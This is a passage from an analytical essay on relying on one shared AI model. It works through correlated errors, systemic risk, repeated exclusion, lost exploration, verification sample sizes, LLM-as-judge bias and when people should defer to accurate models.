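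The answer also depends on which people the model is compared with. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score (lower is better) of a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Earlier research had found such groups as good as a human crowd, but the people in that crowd gave their opinions independently. Traders in a market often know the subject, can bet again when news arrives, and learn from each other's bets. Even if a model matches a panel of generalists, a market's price may still improve its forecasts a lot.

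However, forecasters struggle to add information to a market price they already have. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and include the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the results of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard and found that none, human or AI, reliably beat the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Their similar scores on these questions may partly reflect the price that both could see, so the scores are weak evidence of how much either would add to the other.

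Trading profits are a more direct sign of information that the price lacks. The Hindustan Times article reports that FutureSearch earned 6% on a $100,000 portfolio over about three months by betting where its AI's forecasts differed from the market's. Modest profits over such a short period could be luck, but if they continued, they would show that AI can add to the combined judgment of many people, even though the average of a group of models is less accurate than the market.

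### What people know and how well they use it

People may have useful information and still make a good model's decisions worse. In their 2024 meta-analysis *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments are old by now, but the logic of the result still applies. A team that does worse than its model could have matched it by accepting every answer, so the loss shows that the team combined the two judgments badly, not that the people knew nothing extra.

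Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses, a model is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the doctor is right about 80 of the model's 100 mistakes, so at least one of them is right in 980 cases. But the doctor is also wrong in 180 of the 900 cases the model gets right. Accuracy falls to 80% if the doctor overrules the model whenever they disagree, and to 85% if the doctor overrules it in a random half of those disagreements.

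The doctor improves on the model only by choosing well when to overrule it. Suppose the doctor is more confident when right, and so overrules the model in three quarters of the cases where only the doctor is right, but in just a sixth of those where only the model is right. That corrects 60 mistakes and causes 30 new ones, so accuracy rises to 93%.

Now suppose the model is right 99% of the time and the doctor is as good as before. The model makes ten mistakes in 1,000 cases. The doctor corrects six of them but causes 33 new ones, so accuracy falls to 96.3%. This doctor lowers accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 94.7% of the time. With a better model, the doctor has to be much more certain before overruling it. A hospital that improves its model without changing when doctors overrule it could lose some of the benefit.

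Goel and colleagues measured a similar gap between knowledge and its use, with a smaller, weaker model in place of the doctor. They trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. For comparison, they also trained each larger model on the correct answers. The larger models trained this way were right 86.3% of the time on average, and the smaller models 79.2%. At least one model in the pair was right 89.2% of the time, so only the smaller model was right in 2.9% of cases and only the larger one in 10%.

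Someone who knows only that the two models disagree should therefore choose the stronger model's answer. The weaker model's extra knowledge helps only if there is a way to tell when to trust it. After training on the smaller models' answers, the larger models were right in only about 42% of the cases where the smaller model had been right and the comparison model wrong. They also gained more from this training on tasks where the two models' errors were less alike.

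The information people can add to a model may depend on the kind of question. The Hindustan Times article suggests that people will still be able to gather information in the real world. A person who has visited a factory or spoken to a patient's family may have evidence that isn't in any document a model can read. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment is also better than AI at forecasting several years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

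People may also still add information on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional forecasting questions. But the experts its author spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional ones. They expected it to improve gradually, so the superforecasters' advantage may not last.

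People's judgments are also less useful if they repeat the model's. Spiro tested whether Metaculus users moved towards the models' forecasts after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release. Their forecasts did move that way, but the outcomes explained the movement, since both people and models tended to lean towards the correct answer. After accounting for the outcomes, Spiro found no significant influence from the models, though the test was too small to detect a modest one. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and less experienced people may copy more.

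People can preserve what they know by writing down their own judgment before they see the model's. A fixed rule based on past accuracy can then combine the two, giving a person more weight on the kinds of question where they have corrected the model before and none where they have only added mistakes. Riviere treats his company's AI much like another professional forecaster whose views he considers when making his own predictions. This may work well for someone with his experience, but it relies on his judgment of when to trust the AI.

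Even when people can improve a forecast, the improvement may not be worth the cost. The Hindustan Times article says a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A 2.5% reduction in squared error could be worth the higher price to a central bank setting interest rates, but not to a shop deciding how many umbrellas to order.

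## Does a rare error cost more when everyone makes it at once?

If one shop orders too few umbrellas, it loses some sales, but its customers can go to the next shop. If every shop follows the same model and orders too few in the same wet week, customers can't buy umbrellas elsewhere. The same mistake by each shop therefore does more harm when all the shops make it together. In such cases, a shared model may have to be much more accurate than the separate judges it replaces, as the example of the 100 lenders showed.

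### How rare a shared error has to be

Suppose 1,000 decision-makers each handle a separate case and err independently 5% of the time, and the total harm is the square of the number who err at once. On average, 50 err. The average of a squared number is the square of its average plus its variance, so the expected harm is 50² + 47.5, or about 2,548.

Suppose all 1,000 rely on one model, which is either right for everyone or wrong for everyone. If it also errs 5% of the time, the average number of errors is still 50, but the expected cost is 5% of 1,000², or 50,000, almost 20 times as much. To do as well as the independent deciders, the model must err no more than about 0.25% of the time.

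This threshold is roughly the square of the independent error rate. With *n* deciders, a shared model that errs at rate *q* causes an average harm of *qn*², and independent deciders who err at rate *p* cause about (*pn*)², so *q* must be no higher than about *p*². More accurate deciders are therefore much harder to replace. If they err 1% of the time, the shared model must err no more than about 0.01% of the time.

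The threshold depends heavily on how harm grows with the number of errors.

| Harm from errors made at the same time | Highest error rate at which the shared model does as well |
|---|---|
| Proportional to their number | 5% |
| Grows with the square of their number | 0.25% |
| Grows with the cube of their number | 0.013% |
| None below 100 errors, a fixed disaster from 100 upwards | About one in 12 billion |
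| A fixed disaster as soon as anyone errs | Almost 100% |

In the last row, clustering is an advantage. Suppose a country loses its licence to export beef as soon as one of 1,000 inspectors passes an infected animal. If the inspectors err independently 5% of the time, the country will almost certainly lose its licence. If they all rely on one model with the same error rate, it keeps the licence 95% of the time. Clustered errors are worse only if additional errors do more harm than the first ones.

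Finance probably meets that condition, because healthy banks can take over the customers of one failed bank but not of fifty. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* explains that a bank makes its own failure less likely by spreading its investments, but if many banks spread theirs in similar ways, a regulator also has to worry about several failing together. The Bank of England describes a scenario in which many lenders' models share a weakness. Several large lenders could then suffer losses at once and cut back on lending, or a loss of confidence could spread the damage to others. The Bank cites the 2008 crisis as a precedent, when many institutions mispriced risk together without using modern AI.

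The figures above also assume the model fails for everyone or for no one. A model that reads 1,000 different X-rays will usually get some right and some wrong. The next table keeps the squared cost and the 1,000 independent judges, but varies the correlation between the model's errors for different users.

| Correlation between errors for different users | Highest error rate at which the shared model does as well |
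|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 4.55% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 0.25% |

The judges' errors may be correlated too. If that correlation is 0.2, the judges' expected cost rises from 2,548 to 12,038. Even a model that always fails for everyone at once would then match the judges with an error rate of 1.2%.

### How many different models are enough?

Much of the benefit of independent errors can be had with fewer than 1,000 judges. Suppose the decision-makers are split evenly among several models. Each model errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, and each error affects all of that model's users at once.

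| Number of models | Expected cost | Error rate at which one shared model does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 26,250 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 12,000 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 7,250 | 0.73% |
| 100 | 2,975 | 0.30% |

Ten models achieve 90% of the saving that 1,000 independent judges would. If some models have more users than others, the cost depends on the sum of their squared market shares, a measure of concentration that economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Belgaid uses the same index for farms that follow a model's advice on fertiliser.

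Belgaid's condition for giving every farm the better model can be rearranged to show how heavily the social cost must weigh before a second model is worth using. With many farms and no correlation between the models' common errors, moving some farms to the second model lowers the total loss once

λ > (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (2ρ*r*₁),

where λ is again the weight of the social cost, ρ the shared part of the error, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the squared errors of the better and the worse model. If both models' errors fall to a tenth, this threshold for λ stays the same. What matters is how far the better model leads its rival, not how accurate it is in absolute terms.

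Belgaid calibrated the model with nine kinds of prediction program and five Moroccan cereal crops. For each crop, the farms could be divided among the three most accurate programs, as long as the average squared error stayed within 10% of the best program's. With λ = 20 and ρ = 0.25, the best division lowered the modelled loss by 10.89% for irrigated wheat to 41.53% for silage maize. The most accurate program still served most farms, from 57% for silage maize to about 92% for irrigated wheat. Dividing the farms equally among the three programs would also have lowered the loss, but it would have raised the average squared error by 23% to 99%.

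The absolute savings behind these percentages differ greatly. The best program for irrigated wheat already reproduces more than 99.99% of the variation in the recommendations it learned from, so even its modelled social cost is tiny. By Belgaid's figures, the absolute saving for silage maize is about 550 times that for irrigated wheat. As models become more accurate, adding a second one may therefore still help in principle, but too little to matter.

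Correlated errors can remove the case for adding a second model. Belgaid's formula implies that the second model helps only if the correlation between the two models' common errors is below √(*r*₁/*r*₂). Averaging a crowd's estimate with a better model's improves on the model's estimate under the same condition. The limit is about 0.92 for the two best silage maize programs and 0.68 for the two best irrigated wheat programs. In Belgaid's calculations, the savings fall to between 1.19% and 15.94% at a correlation of 0.5 and disappear at about 0.95.

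Belgaid assumed these correlations, like λ and ρ, rather than measuring them. The programs also learned to reproduce the advice of Fertimap, an existing recommendation service, rather than to predict harvests. If Fertimap gives bad advice for some type of soil, all the programs will probably repeat it, and dividing farms among them won't help.

### Shared failures in practice

One shared model with well-documented failures is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, hundreds of American hospitals were using the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Given one patient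 with sepsis and one without, it would have assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Many hospitals thus relied on the same poor model, but the harm probably grew in proportion to the number of errors, because a missed case in one hospital doesn't make a missed case in another more dangerous. Staff could still recognise sepsis without an alert, so the figures don't show how many patients went untreated. The example is better evidence that users can greatly overestimate a widely used model than that simultaneous errors do extra harm.

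The updated model's errors are also spread unevenly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The updated model scored between 82% and 92% on a measure where the first version scored 63%, but results differed greatly between institutions and there were still many false alarms. A shared model can be accurate enough to replace local judgment in one hospital but not in another.

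Harm can also grow quickly when a shared system stops working. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused a worldwide computer outage that interrupted important banking and payment services. The Bank of England warns that an outage of a widely used AI model could similarly leave many firms unable to make urgent payments. Better predictions wouldn't reduce this risk, because even a model that is never wrong can go offline. But protection against an outage requires only a working substitute, not judges who disagree, and that substitute could be a second copy of the same model on separate computers.

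### When the same people bear the errors

Errors can also cluster on the same people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that identifies patients who need additional care. The algorithm used past health spending as a measure of illness. Because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it selected too few Black patients. A patient who moved to another hospital with the same algorithm would face the same error again.

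Averages can hide this sort of clustering. Bommasani and colleagues found that, across all positions in the pymetrics hiring data, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning threshold. But the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8 at 10.6% of the individual positions examined, which received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Like the vendor's clustered rejections, these unequal recommendations are not necessarily errors.

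Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that repeated exclusion is a wrong of its own, whatever group a person belongs to. In their view, an employer who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces generally doesn't wrong the others. But if many employers use the same tool, the people it rejects may have nowhere else to apply. Losing access to a whole field such as employment or credit can deprive people of the freedom to shape their lives, leave them among the worst off, or keep them at the bottom of a social hierarchy.

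Creel and Hellman argue that accuracy doesn't fully answer this complaint. An accurate tool gives an employer a reason to reject someone, which an arbitrary tool doesn't. But the reason is only that rejecting them serves the employer's interests, which may not justify excluding a person from most jobs.

Creel and Hellman also point out that equally accurate models can exclude different people. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, including Juan and Alice. One model's only mistake is to reject Juan, and another's is to reject Alice. If every employer uses the first model, none will accept Juan. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random between such models for each decision. Juan's chance of rejection by ten employers in a row would then be one in 1,024. This keeps decisions diverse without lowering average accuracy, but it works only where equally accurate models make different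 mistakes.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whether or not the firms share a ranking. When firms rank independently, even a candidate whom every firm ranks second can miss out if each firm has a different favourite, so someone can be excluded without every firm ranking them near the bottom.

This reply works well against measures that count rejections but ignore how many jobs are available. Kim and colleagues define systemic exclusion as getting no interviews at all. If ten firms each interview a random quarter of the applicants, about 5.6% get no interview, compared with 75% if all ten interview the same quarter. Yet the firms may have the same number of jobs to fill in both cases. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can give a candidate practice and confidence, but think it is usually worth little if it doesn't lead to a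 job.

But the number of people without jobs and the average number of errors don't show whether the harm falls repeatedly on the same people. Suppose the 90 jobs last one year and everyone then reapplies. Over five years there are 50 person-years of unemployment however the firms choose. If a shared model always ranks the same ten people last, each of them is out of work for all five years. If a lottery decides every year, the chance that a given person misses out every time is one in 100,000. If the harm to each person grows with the square of the years without work, the total is 250 in the first case and about 70 in the second. Harm plausibly grows faster than the time out of work, because long unemployment uses up savings and makes employers less likely to offer an interview.

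Hedden and Raghavan doubt that using different models would spread unemployment more evenly than sharing one, because a good shared model would change its ranking as people gained skills, and different models can keep excluding the same person. In one of their examples, one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still gets no job. They add that a group of firms that judges candidates accurately should make similar choices from year to year.

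Greater accuracy reduces the number of people whom firms exclude by mistake, but it doesn't stop the least suitable candidates from losing every year, and may make that more likely. Independent judges who are all good at finding the best candidates wouldn't prevent it either. People who object to this outcome need a lottery, more jobs or support for those without work.

### Goods that are not limited in number

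The reply that the number of jobs is fixed doesn't work where one person's success takes nothing from anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as an example, though they expect festivals to choose different winners anyway, since nobody would watch a second ceremony with the same ones. They leave the question open for medicine and criminal justice. Cohen and colleagues mention salons that offer discounts through the same advertising system, so the same customer may get no offer from any of them.

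Medical diagnosis is a more serious case, because diagnosing one patient doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed. Suppose a model misses a disease in 5% of the people who have it. If every hospital uses it and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, a second visit doesn't help, and 5% remain undiagnosed. If patients visit two hospitals that each miss 5% of cases independently, and one correct diagnosis is enough, only 0.25% remain undiagnosed. The shared model would have to miss only 0.25% of cases to match that. Independent judges therefore reduce how many people go undiagnosed, as well as changing which people do.

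Independent second opinions also produce more false diagnoses. If each hospital wrongly diagnoses 5% of healthy people, 9.75% of those who visit two independent hospitals will get at least one false diagnosis, compared with 5% if both hospitals use the same model. Whether independent opinions are better then depends on how harmful a missed disease is relative to needless treatment.

Loans are an intermediate case. Hedden and Raghavan treat the total amount lenders want to lend as roughly fixed, so a shared model would mainly change who borrows. But that total can shrink when many lenders lose money together, as in the Bank of England's scenario. A shared error could then reduce the number of loans as well as send them to the wrong borrowers.

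In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) question whether societies should accept a fixed number of opportunities. They draw on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow points people must pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. In one of their examples, a society gives all its wealth and esteem to warriors and chooses them by a single test. Even if the test were fair and every child had the same training, people with other talents would have no way to succeed.

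Neither a perfectly accurate test of fighting ability nor a hundred independent tests of it would solve this problem. The society would also need to value scribes and craftspeople, and to judge them by other standards. Jain and colleagues' argument therefore holds no matter how much accuracy improves, but it supports having diverse goals and criteria, not diverse errors about a single goal.

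## Can people who all rely on one model keep learning and find its mistakes?

The thresholds so far compare error rates that are fixed and already known. In practice, people have to find out how often a model errs, and their own decisions affect what they can find out. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If every lender follows the same model and refuses the same applicant, nobody learns it, and the model can keep wrongly refusing similar applicants for years.

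### How the better option can stay untried

Computer scientists study this difficulty through the multi-armed bandit problem. A player faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts, plays one at a time, and sees only what that machine pays. A greedy player always chooses the machine with the best record. If the best machine happens to pay badly at first, the greedy player may abandon it and never learn that it is the best.

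Hedden and Raghavan reject most objections to monoculture, but they think the one about learning may be the most compelling. They give the example of a recruitment platform that stops showing a candidate's profile after the first few recruiters happen to scroll past it. The candidate may be excellent, but the platform collects no more evidence about them.

Suppose the standard treatment for a disease is known to work for 50% of patients, and a new one works for 60%, though nobody knows this yet. A group of hospitals tries the new treatment on five patients and keeps using it as long as it has worked for at least half of the patients so far. If its success rate falls below half, the hospitals return to the standard treatment and get no more results for the new one. They will eventually abandon the better treatment 53% of the time.

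| Arrangement | Chance that every group abandons the better treatment | Average share of groups that abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| One group, starting with 5 patients | 53% | 53% |
| Five separate groups, starting with 5 patients each | 4% | 53% |
| One group, starting with 25 patients | 26% | 26% |

When five groups work separately, at least one almost always keeps using the new treatment long enough to show that it is better. A single group would have to start with about 95 patients to be equally unlikely to abandon the treatment. But until the five groups compare their results, more of their patients get the worse treatment than if they had pooled their first 25 results.

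Hedden and Raghavan prove a general theorem of this kind. Two options each succeed with some fixed probability, and everyone sees the same small starting sample of results from both. In the monoculture, each person also sees the results of everyone who chose before. In the polyculture, people are divided into *k* groups, and each person also sees earlier results from their own group only. Everyone chooses the option that looks better from the results they have seen. Over a long enough period, an observer who looks at all the results at the end and picks the option with the higher success rate will pick the wrong one more often in the monoculture.

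The proof relies on the fact that a greedy group eventually stops switching between options. Let *W* be the probability, given the starting sample, that a group settles on the worse option. A monoculture is a single group, so in the long run the observer is wrong with probability *W*. In a polyculture, if groups settle on different options, results for both accumulate and the observer can tell which is better. The observer is also right if all the groups settle on the better option. The observer can therefore be wrong only if all *k* groups settle on the worse option, which has probability *W* to the power *k*.

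The groups share a starting sample, so their errors are correlated, which weakens the effect. If *W* is 20% for every starting sample, five groups all settle on the worse option only 0.03% of the time. Suppose instead that a quarter of starting samples are misleading enough to raise *W* to 80%, and that *W* is almost zero for the rest. *W* still averages 20%, but all five groups now settle on the worse option about 8% of the time.

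A larger starting sample is like a model that is more accurate from the start. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 people, the monoculture identified the better option less often than the polyculture at every starting sample size they tried. More starting information reduces the risk of settling on the worse option, but in their setting it never eliminates that risk.

### Experimenting with a shared model

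Firms that compete for workers can't all choose the same person, so even a shared ranking forces most of them to try someone lower on the list. Hedden and Raghavan tested whether this solves the problem by simulating a market with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Each firm started with five observations of every candidate. In the monoculture all firms had the same five, and in the polyculture each had its own. After each round, every firm learned how all the hires had performed, information that real firms would rarely disclose.

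The polyculture's firms still hired better people over the 200 rounds, and an observer with all the information at the end made fewer mistakes about who the best candidates were. But the polyculture also started with more information. With 20 firms, for example, it had 100 observations of each candidate, while the monoculture had five. When Hedden and Raghavan gave all the firms the polyculture's pooled observations, the firms hired much better people than in the polyculture, and the observer identified the best candidates about equally well. As with ensembles in hiring, much of the apparent benefit of separate judgment came from the larger number of judgments.

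A single model can also deliberately try uncertain options. The well-known upper confidence bound algorithm ranks options by an optimistic estimate of their value, which gives a bonus to those with few results. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of one large company's hiring data in which such an algorithm selected a more demographically diverse set of candidates than greedy algorithms did, because its estimates for candidates from minority backgrounds were more uncertain.

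For the group to keep learning, somebody has to accept an option that currently looks worse. Hedden and Raghavan point out that nobody wants to buy a car that is probably inferior just to inform later buyers. But they argue that large platforms such as Google and Netflix already experiment on their users without driving them away. Users who have different tastes, ignore some recommendations or enjoy taking risks also provide new information without anyone planning it.

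A small amount of experimenting can be enough. If the hospitals that had abandoned the new treatment still gave it to a random 1% of 100,000 patients, they would get 1,000 results, easily enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points. If the treatment were ten points worse, about 100 fewer patients would be cured because of the experiment. The hospitals need to vary what they do, but they could all follow the same model's recommendations on when to experiment.

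### Scientists who share their results too soon

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem among human researchers. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers who give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better than the old one. Only the two who favour it test it. The treatment is better, but both get slightly discouraging results, which happens 16% of the time in the example. If all four see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46%, and everyone abandons the treatment. If she had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 56%, and she would have run another test.

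Zollman then simulated larger communities of researchers who update their beliefs correctly on the results they see. Those who saw only two neighbours' results found the better treatment more often than those who saw everyone's, because bad luck in one part of the community didn't immediately discourage the rest. But they took much longer. A model that learns from all its users and advises all of them puts them in much the same position as the researchers who saw everyone's results.

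The benefit of limiting communication depends heavily on how hard the question is. In Zollman's original simulations, one option succeeded 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that limiting communication improved accuracy only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the options were nearly equal. Under other conditions, it only slowed learning.

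In the hospital example, if the new treatment works for 80% of patients instead of 60%, a single group that starts with five patients abandons it only 7% of the time, and one that starts with 25 almost never does. Keeping groups apart therefore matters most when each result provides little evidence and people act on it quickly.

Groups also need to stop working separately at some point. Rosenstock and colleagues describe later work by Zollman, who found that communities benefit from a range of opinions for a time, and that stubborn researchers can preserve this range even when they share their results. In the hospital example, the five groups benefit from having worked separately only once they compare their results.

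### How many checks an accurate model needs

Finding a shared model's mistakes requires evidence about the truth that doesn't come from the model. Suppose someone checks *n* randomly chosen decisions against such evidence and finds no errors. If the model errs at rate *e* and the errors are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so finding no errors gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

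In the previous section's example of 1,000 decision-makers, the error-rate threshold for a shared model was 0.25% if it replaced judges who err independently 5% of the time, and about 0.01% if they err 1% of the time. Showing that a model meets these thresholds takes many checks, and more if the checkers find any errors.

| Errors found | Checks needed to show a rate below 0.25% | Checks needed to show a rate below 0.01% |
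|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1,900 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 2,520 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 4,200 | 105,000 |

A model with an error rate well below the threshold may still fail the shortest test, which requires 1,200 checks without an error. If its true error rate is 0.1%, it has only a 30% chance of passing.

The result holds only for cases like those in the sample. If 1% of the 1,200 patients in a test have an unusual condition, the test includes only about 12 such cases. Even if the model gets all 12 right, its error rate for that condition could be as high as 22%. A model that passes the test in one country may also do worse in another, where patients or equipment differ.

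More seriously, the 0.25% threshold was for a model that is right or wrong for everyone at once. When errors coincide, checking 1,000 users on the same day provides only one independent observation. If the model makes a new shared judgment every week, collecting 1,200 observations takes 23 years. Collecting that many judgments about whether a recession is coming would take far longer, and the developers would replace the model many times before then. So it is hardest to show that a model is accurate enough where shared errors do the most harm.

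Sometimes the truth is in dispute. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem for developers who build AI to detect misinformation. To know that the system is reliable, they must know that the claims it flags are misleading. But if they use the system to identify misleading claims, they must already know that it is reliable. They need some other way to assess either the claims or the system.

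### Models as graders

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. If the two models make the same mistakes, the grader will mark those mistakes as correct.

Kim and colleagues tested this using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They used the most accurate model from each company as a grader, scoring other models by how often they matched its answers. The scores were too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. They were too low for more accurate models, because correct answers were marked wrong on questions the grader had missed.

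Suppose a grader is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and scores other models by how many of their answers match its own. A weaker model is right on 700, including 680 that the grader also gets right. Both are wrong on 80, and they give the same wrong answer on 48 of these, so the weaker model scores 680 + 48, or 728. A better model that is right on 950 questions might share 880 right answers and 18 wrong ones with the grader, for a score of 898. An exact copy of the grader would score 1,000. If people who all rely on one model also use that model to check its answers, they will therefore find errors only where its answers are inconsistent.

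People can correct a grader's scores if they know how often it errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two rates: *q*₁, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and *q*₀, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A model with true accuracy θ then gets an average score of

*q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

In one of the paper's examples, *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 70%. By this formula, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. Anyone who knows both rates can solve for θ, but estimating them requires a set of human-graded answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing two models is riskier than measuring one, because the grader's error rates may differ between them. This fits what Kim and colleagues found. They recommend adjusting the scores with known correct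 answers, separately for each pair of grader and model.

Adding graders helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have been expected to produce fewer than one such item.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that errors were more strongly correlated among the best models. Three leading models from different companies each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. A group of eleven, made up of six leading models and five weaker open ones, was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders. But the majority vote of the three leading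 models was more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the eleven.

The weaker models may still help to find mistakes, since their errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the leading models. Suppose a weaker model with 66% accuracy checks a leading one with 92% accuracy, and their errors are independent. The weaker model would disagree with 66% of the leading model's mistakes. But people would have to review the 37% of cases where the two disagree, and the leading model would be right in about six out of seven of them. The check therefore helps only if someone has the time and knowledge to settle the disagreements.

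### When to defer to a more accurate model

A person who disagrees with a much more accurate model will usually be wrong. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies a debate about human experts to the question of whether that person should simply adopt the model's answer. Preemptionism, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended for human authorities, holds that a reliable authority's view should replace your own reasons for or against a claim. On the total evidence view, you should instead add the authority's view to your own reasons and give it great weight.

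The main argument for preemptionism is that if an authority has a better track record than you, mixing in your own opinion risks making you less accurate. The earlier example of a doctor who overruled a 99% accurate model too often shows how this can happen.

Lange objects that an authority may not have considered everything you know, and that people may assume an AI system has done so because it is usually right. Users may also find it hard to notice when an AI system is going wrong, because it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. And someone who adopts an unexplained answer and discards their own reasons has none left to fall back on.

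Lange therefore recommends that people defer to a reliable system by default. But they should withhold or reconsider their deference if the question is outside the field in which the system has proved itself, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that the system probably didn't consider.

This advice usually leads to the same action as preemptionism, but it allows exceptions, and Bayes' rule shows how strong the reasons for one must be. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If an independent doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with the model, the model is still 96% likely to be right. If instead a new laboratory test that errs once in 200 cases contradicts the model, the test is 67% likely to be right. Ideally, then, people should weigh all the evidence,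 as the total evidence view holds. Preemptionism may still give better results for people who can't tell a strong reason from a weak one.

Two of Lange's exceptions are harder to use when everyone consults the same model. If no person is comparably reliable, there is no comparable authority to disagree with the model. And evidence of repeated errors appears only if someone has looked for them. So as people defer more completely, they become less able to tell whether they should still defer.

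Much of this conflict disappears if doctors record their own diagnosis first, as suggested earlier, but treat the patient according to the model's diagnosis unless there is a strong reason not to. The hospital still gets an independent opinion to compare with the model's. But this doesn't help with exploration, because a doctor's opinion about an untried treatment doesn't show how well it would have worked.

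### A few checkers or many?

A few people can measure a model's average error rate. The 1,200 checks above would be enough whether the model makes 100,000 decisions a year or ten million, as long as the sample is random and the errors are independent. Independent checking therefore doesn't require a separate judge for every user.

Finding rare mistakes takes more work. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that developers can test only a tiny sample of a system's decisions, and that many people challenging one another in public debate can check far more. Suppose a model wrongly rejects everyone in a group that makes up one in 10,000 applicants. A sample of 1,200 applicants has only an 11% chance of including a member of that group. For a 95% chance, the checkers need about 30,000.

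At ten minutes each, 30,000 checks would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year, and would cover 0.3% of ten million annual decisions. But if the three checkers trained together and see the same files as the model, they may reject the same group it does. A few checkers with different training and sources of information could then find more mistakes than a large department whose members all think alike.

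Applicants often know things that aren't in the file, such as that the model has confused them with someone else. A right to appeal to a person who can consider new evidence uses this knowledge without requiring a separate judge for every decision. Appeals work less well for people who don't know that a model has made a mistake about them, such as a patient with an undiagnosed disease. Random checks are more useful for them.

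### Whether people will still be able to check

People can catch a model's mistakes only while they have the skill to recognise them. Lange warns that doctors, lawyers and engineers who regularly defer to AI may gradually lose this skill, and would then be unprepared when a situation falls outside the model's training. Lange does not measure how much skill they lose or how quickly.

Lange expects the total evidence view to reduce the loss, because experts have to stay alert for exceptions. But a very accurate model gives them little practice at this. A doctor who handles 1,000 cases a year alongside a model that is right 99% of the time will encounter about ten of its mistakes, or about one if the model is right 99.9% of the time. Looking out for these mistakes may also exercise different skills from making a diagnosis.

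Regular practice without the model's help is probably a better safeguard. If the doctor diagnoses a random 5% of patients before seeing the model's answer, she gets 50 practice cases a year. Twenty-four such doctors would produce the 1,200 independent opinions needed for a basic check, although the hospital would still need further tests or later results to settle disagreements. If the hospital normally acts on the model's answer, the practice takes time but barely reduces accuracy. Doctors could also practise on old cases with known outcomes, which would preserve their skills but wouldn't test the model on new patients.

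Loss of skill can also distort the comparison between the model and the people it replaces. Suppose everyone adopts a model that errs 0.5% of the time, even though that is above the 0.25% threshold. If people's own error rate then rises from 5% to 10% because they are out of practice, the threshold rises to about 1%. A new comparison would favour the model, even though it had not improved and the people would have done better with their original skills.

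## What would accuracy mean in moral questions?

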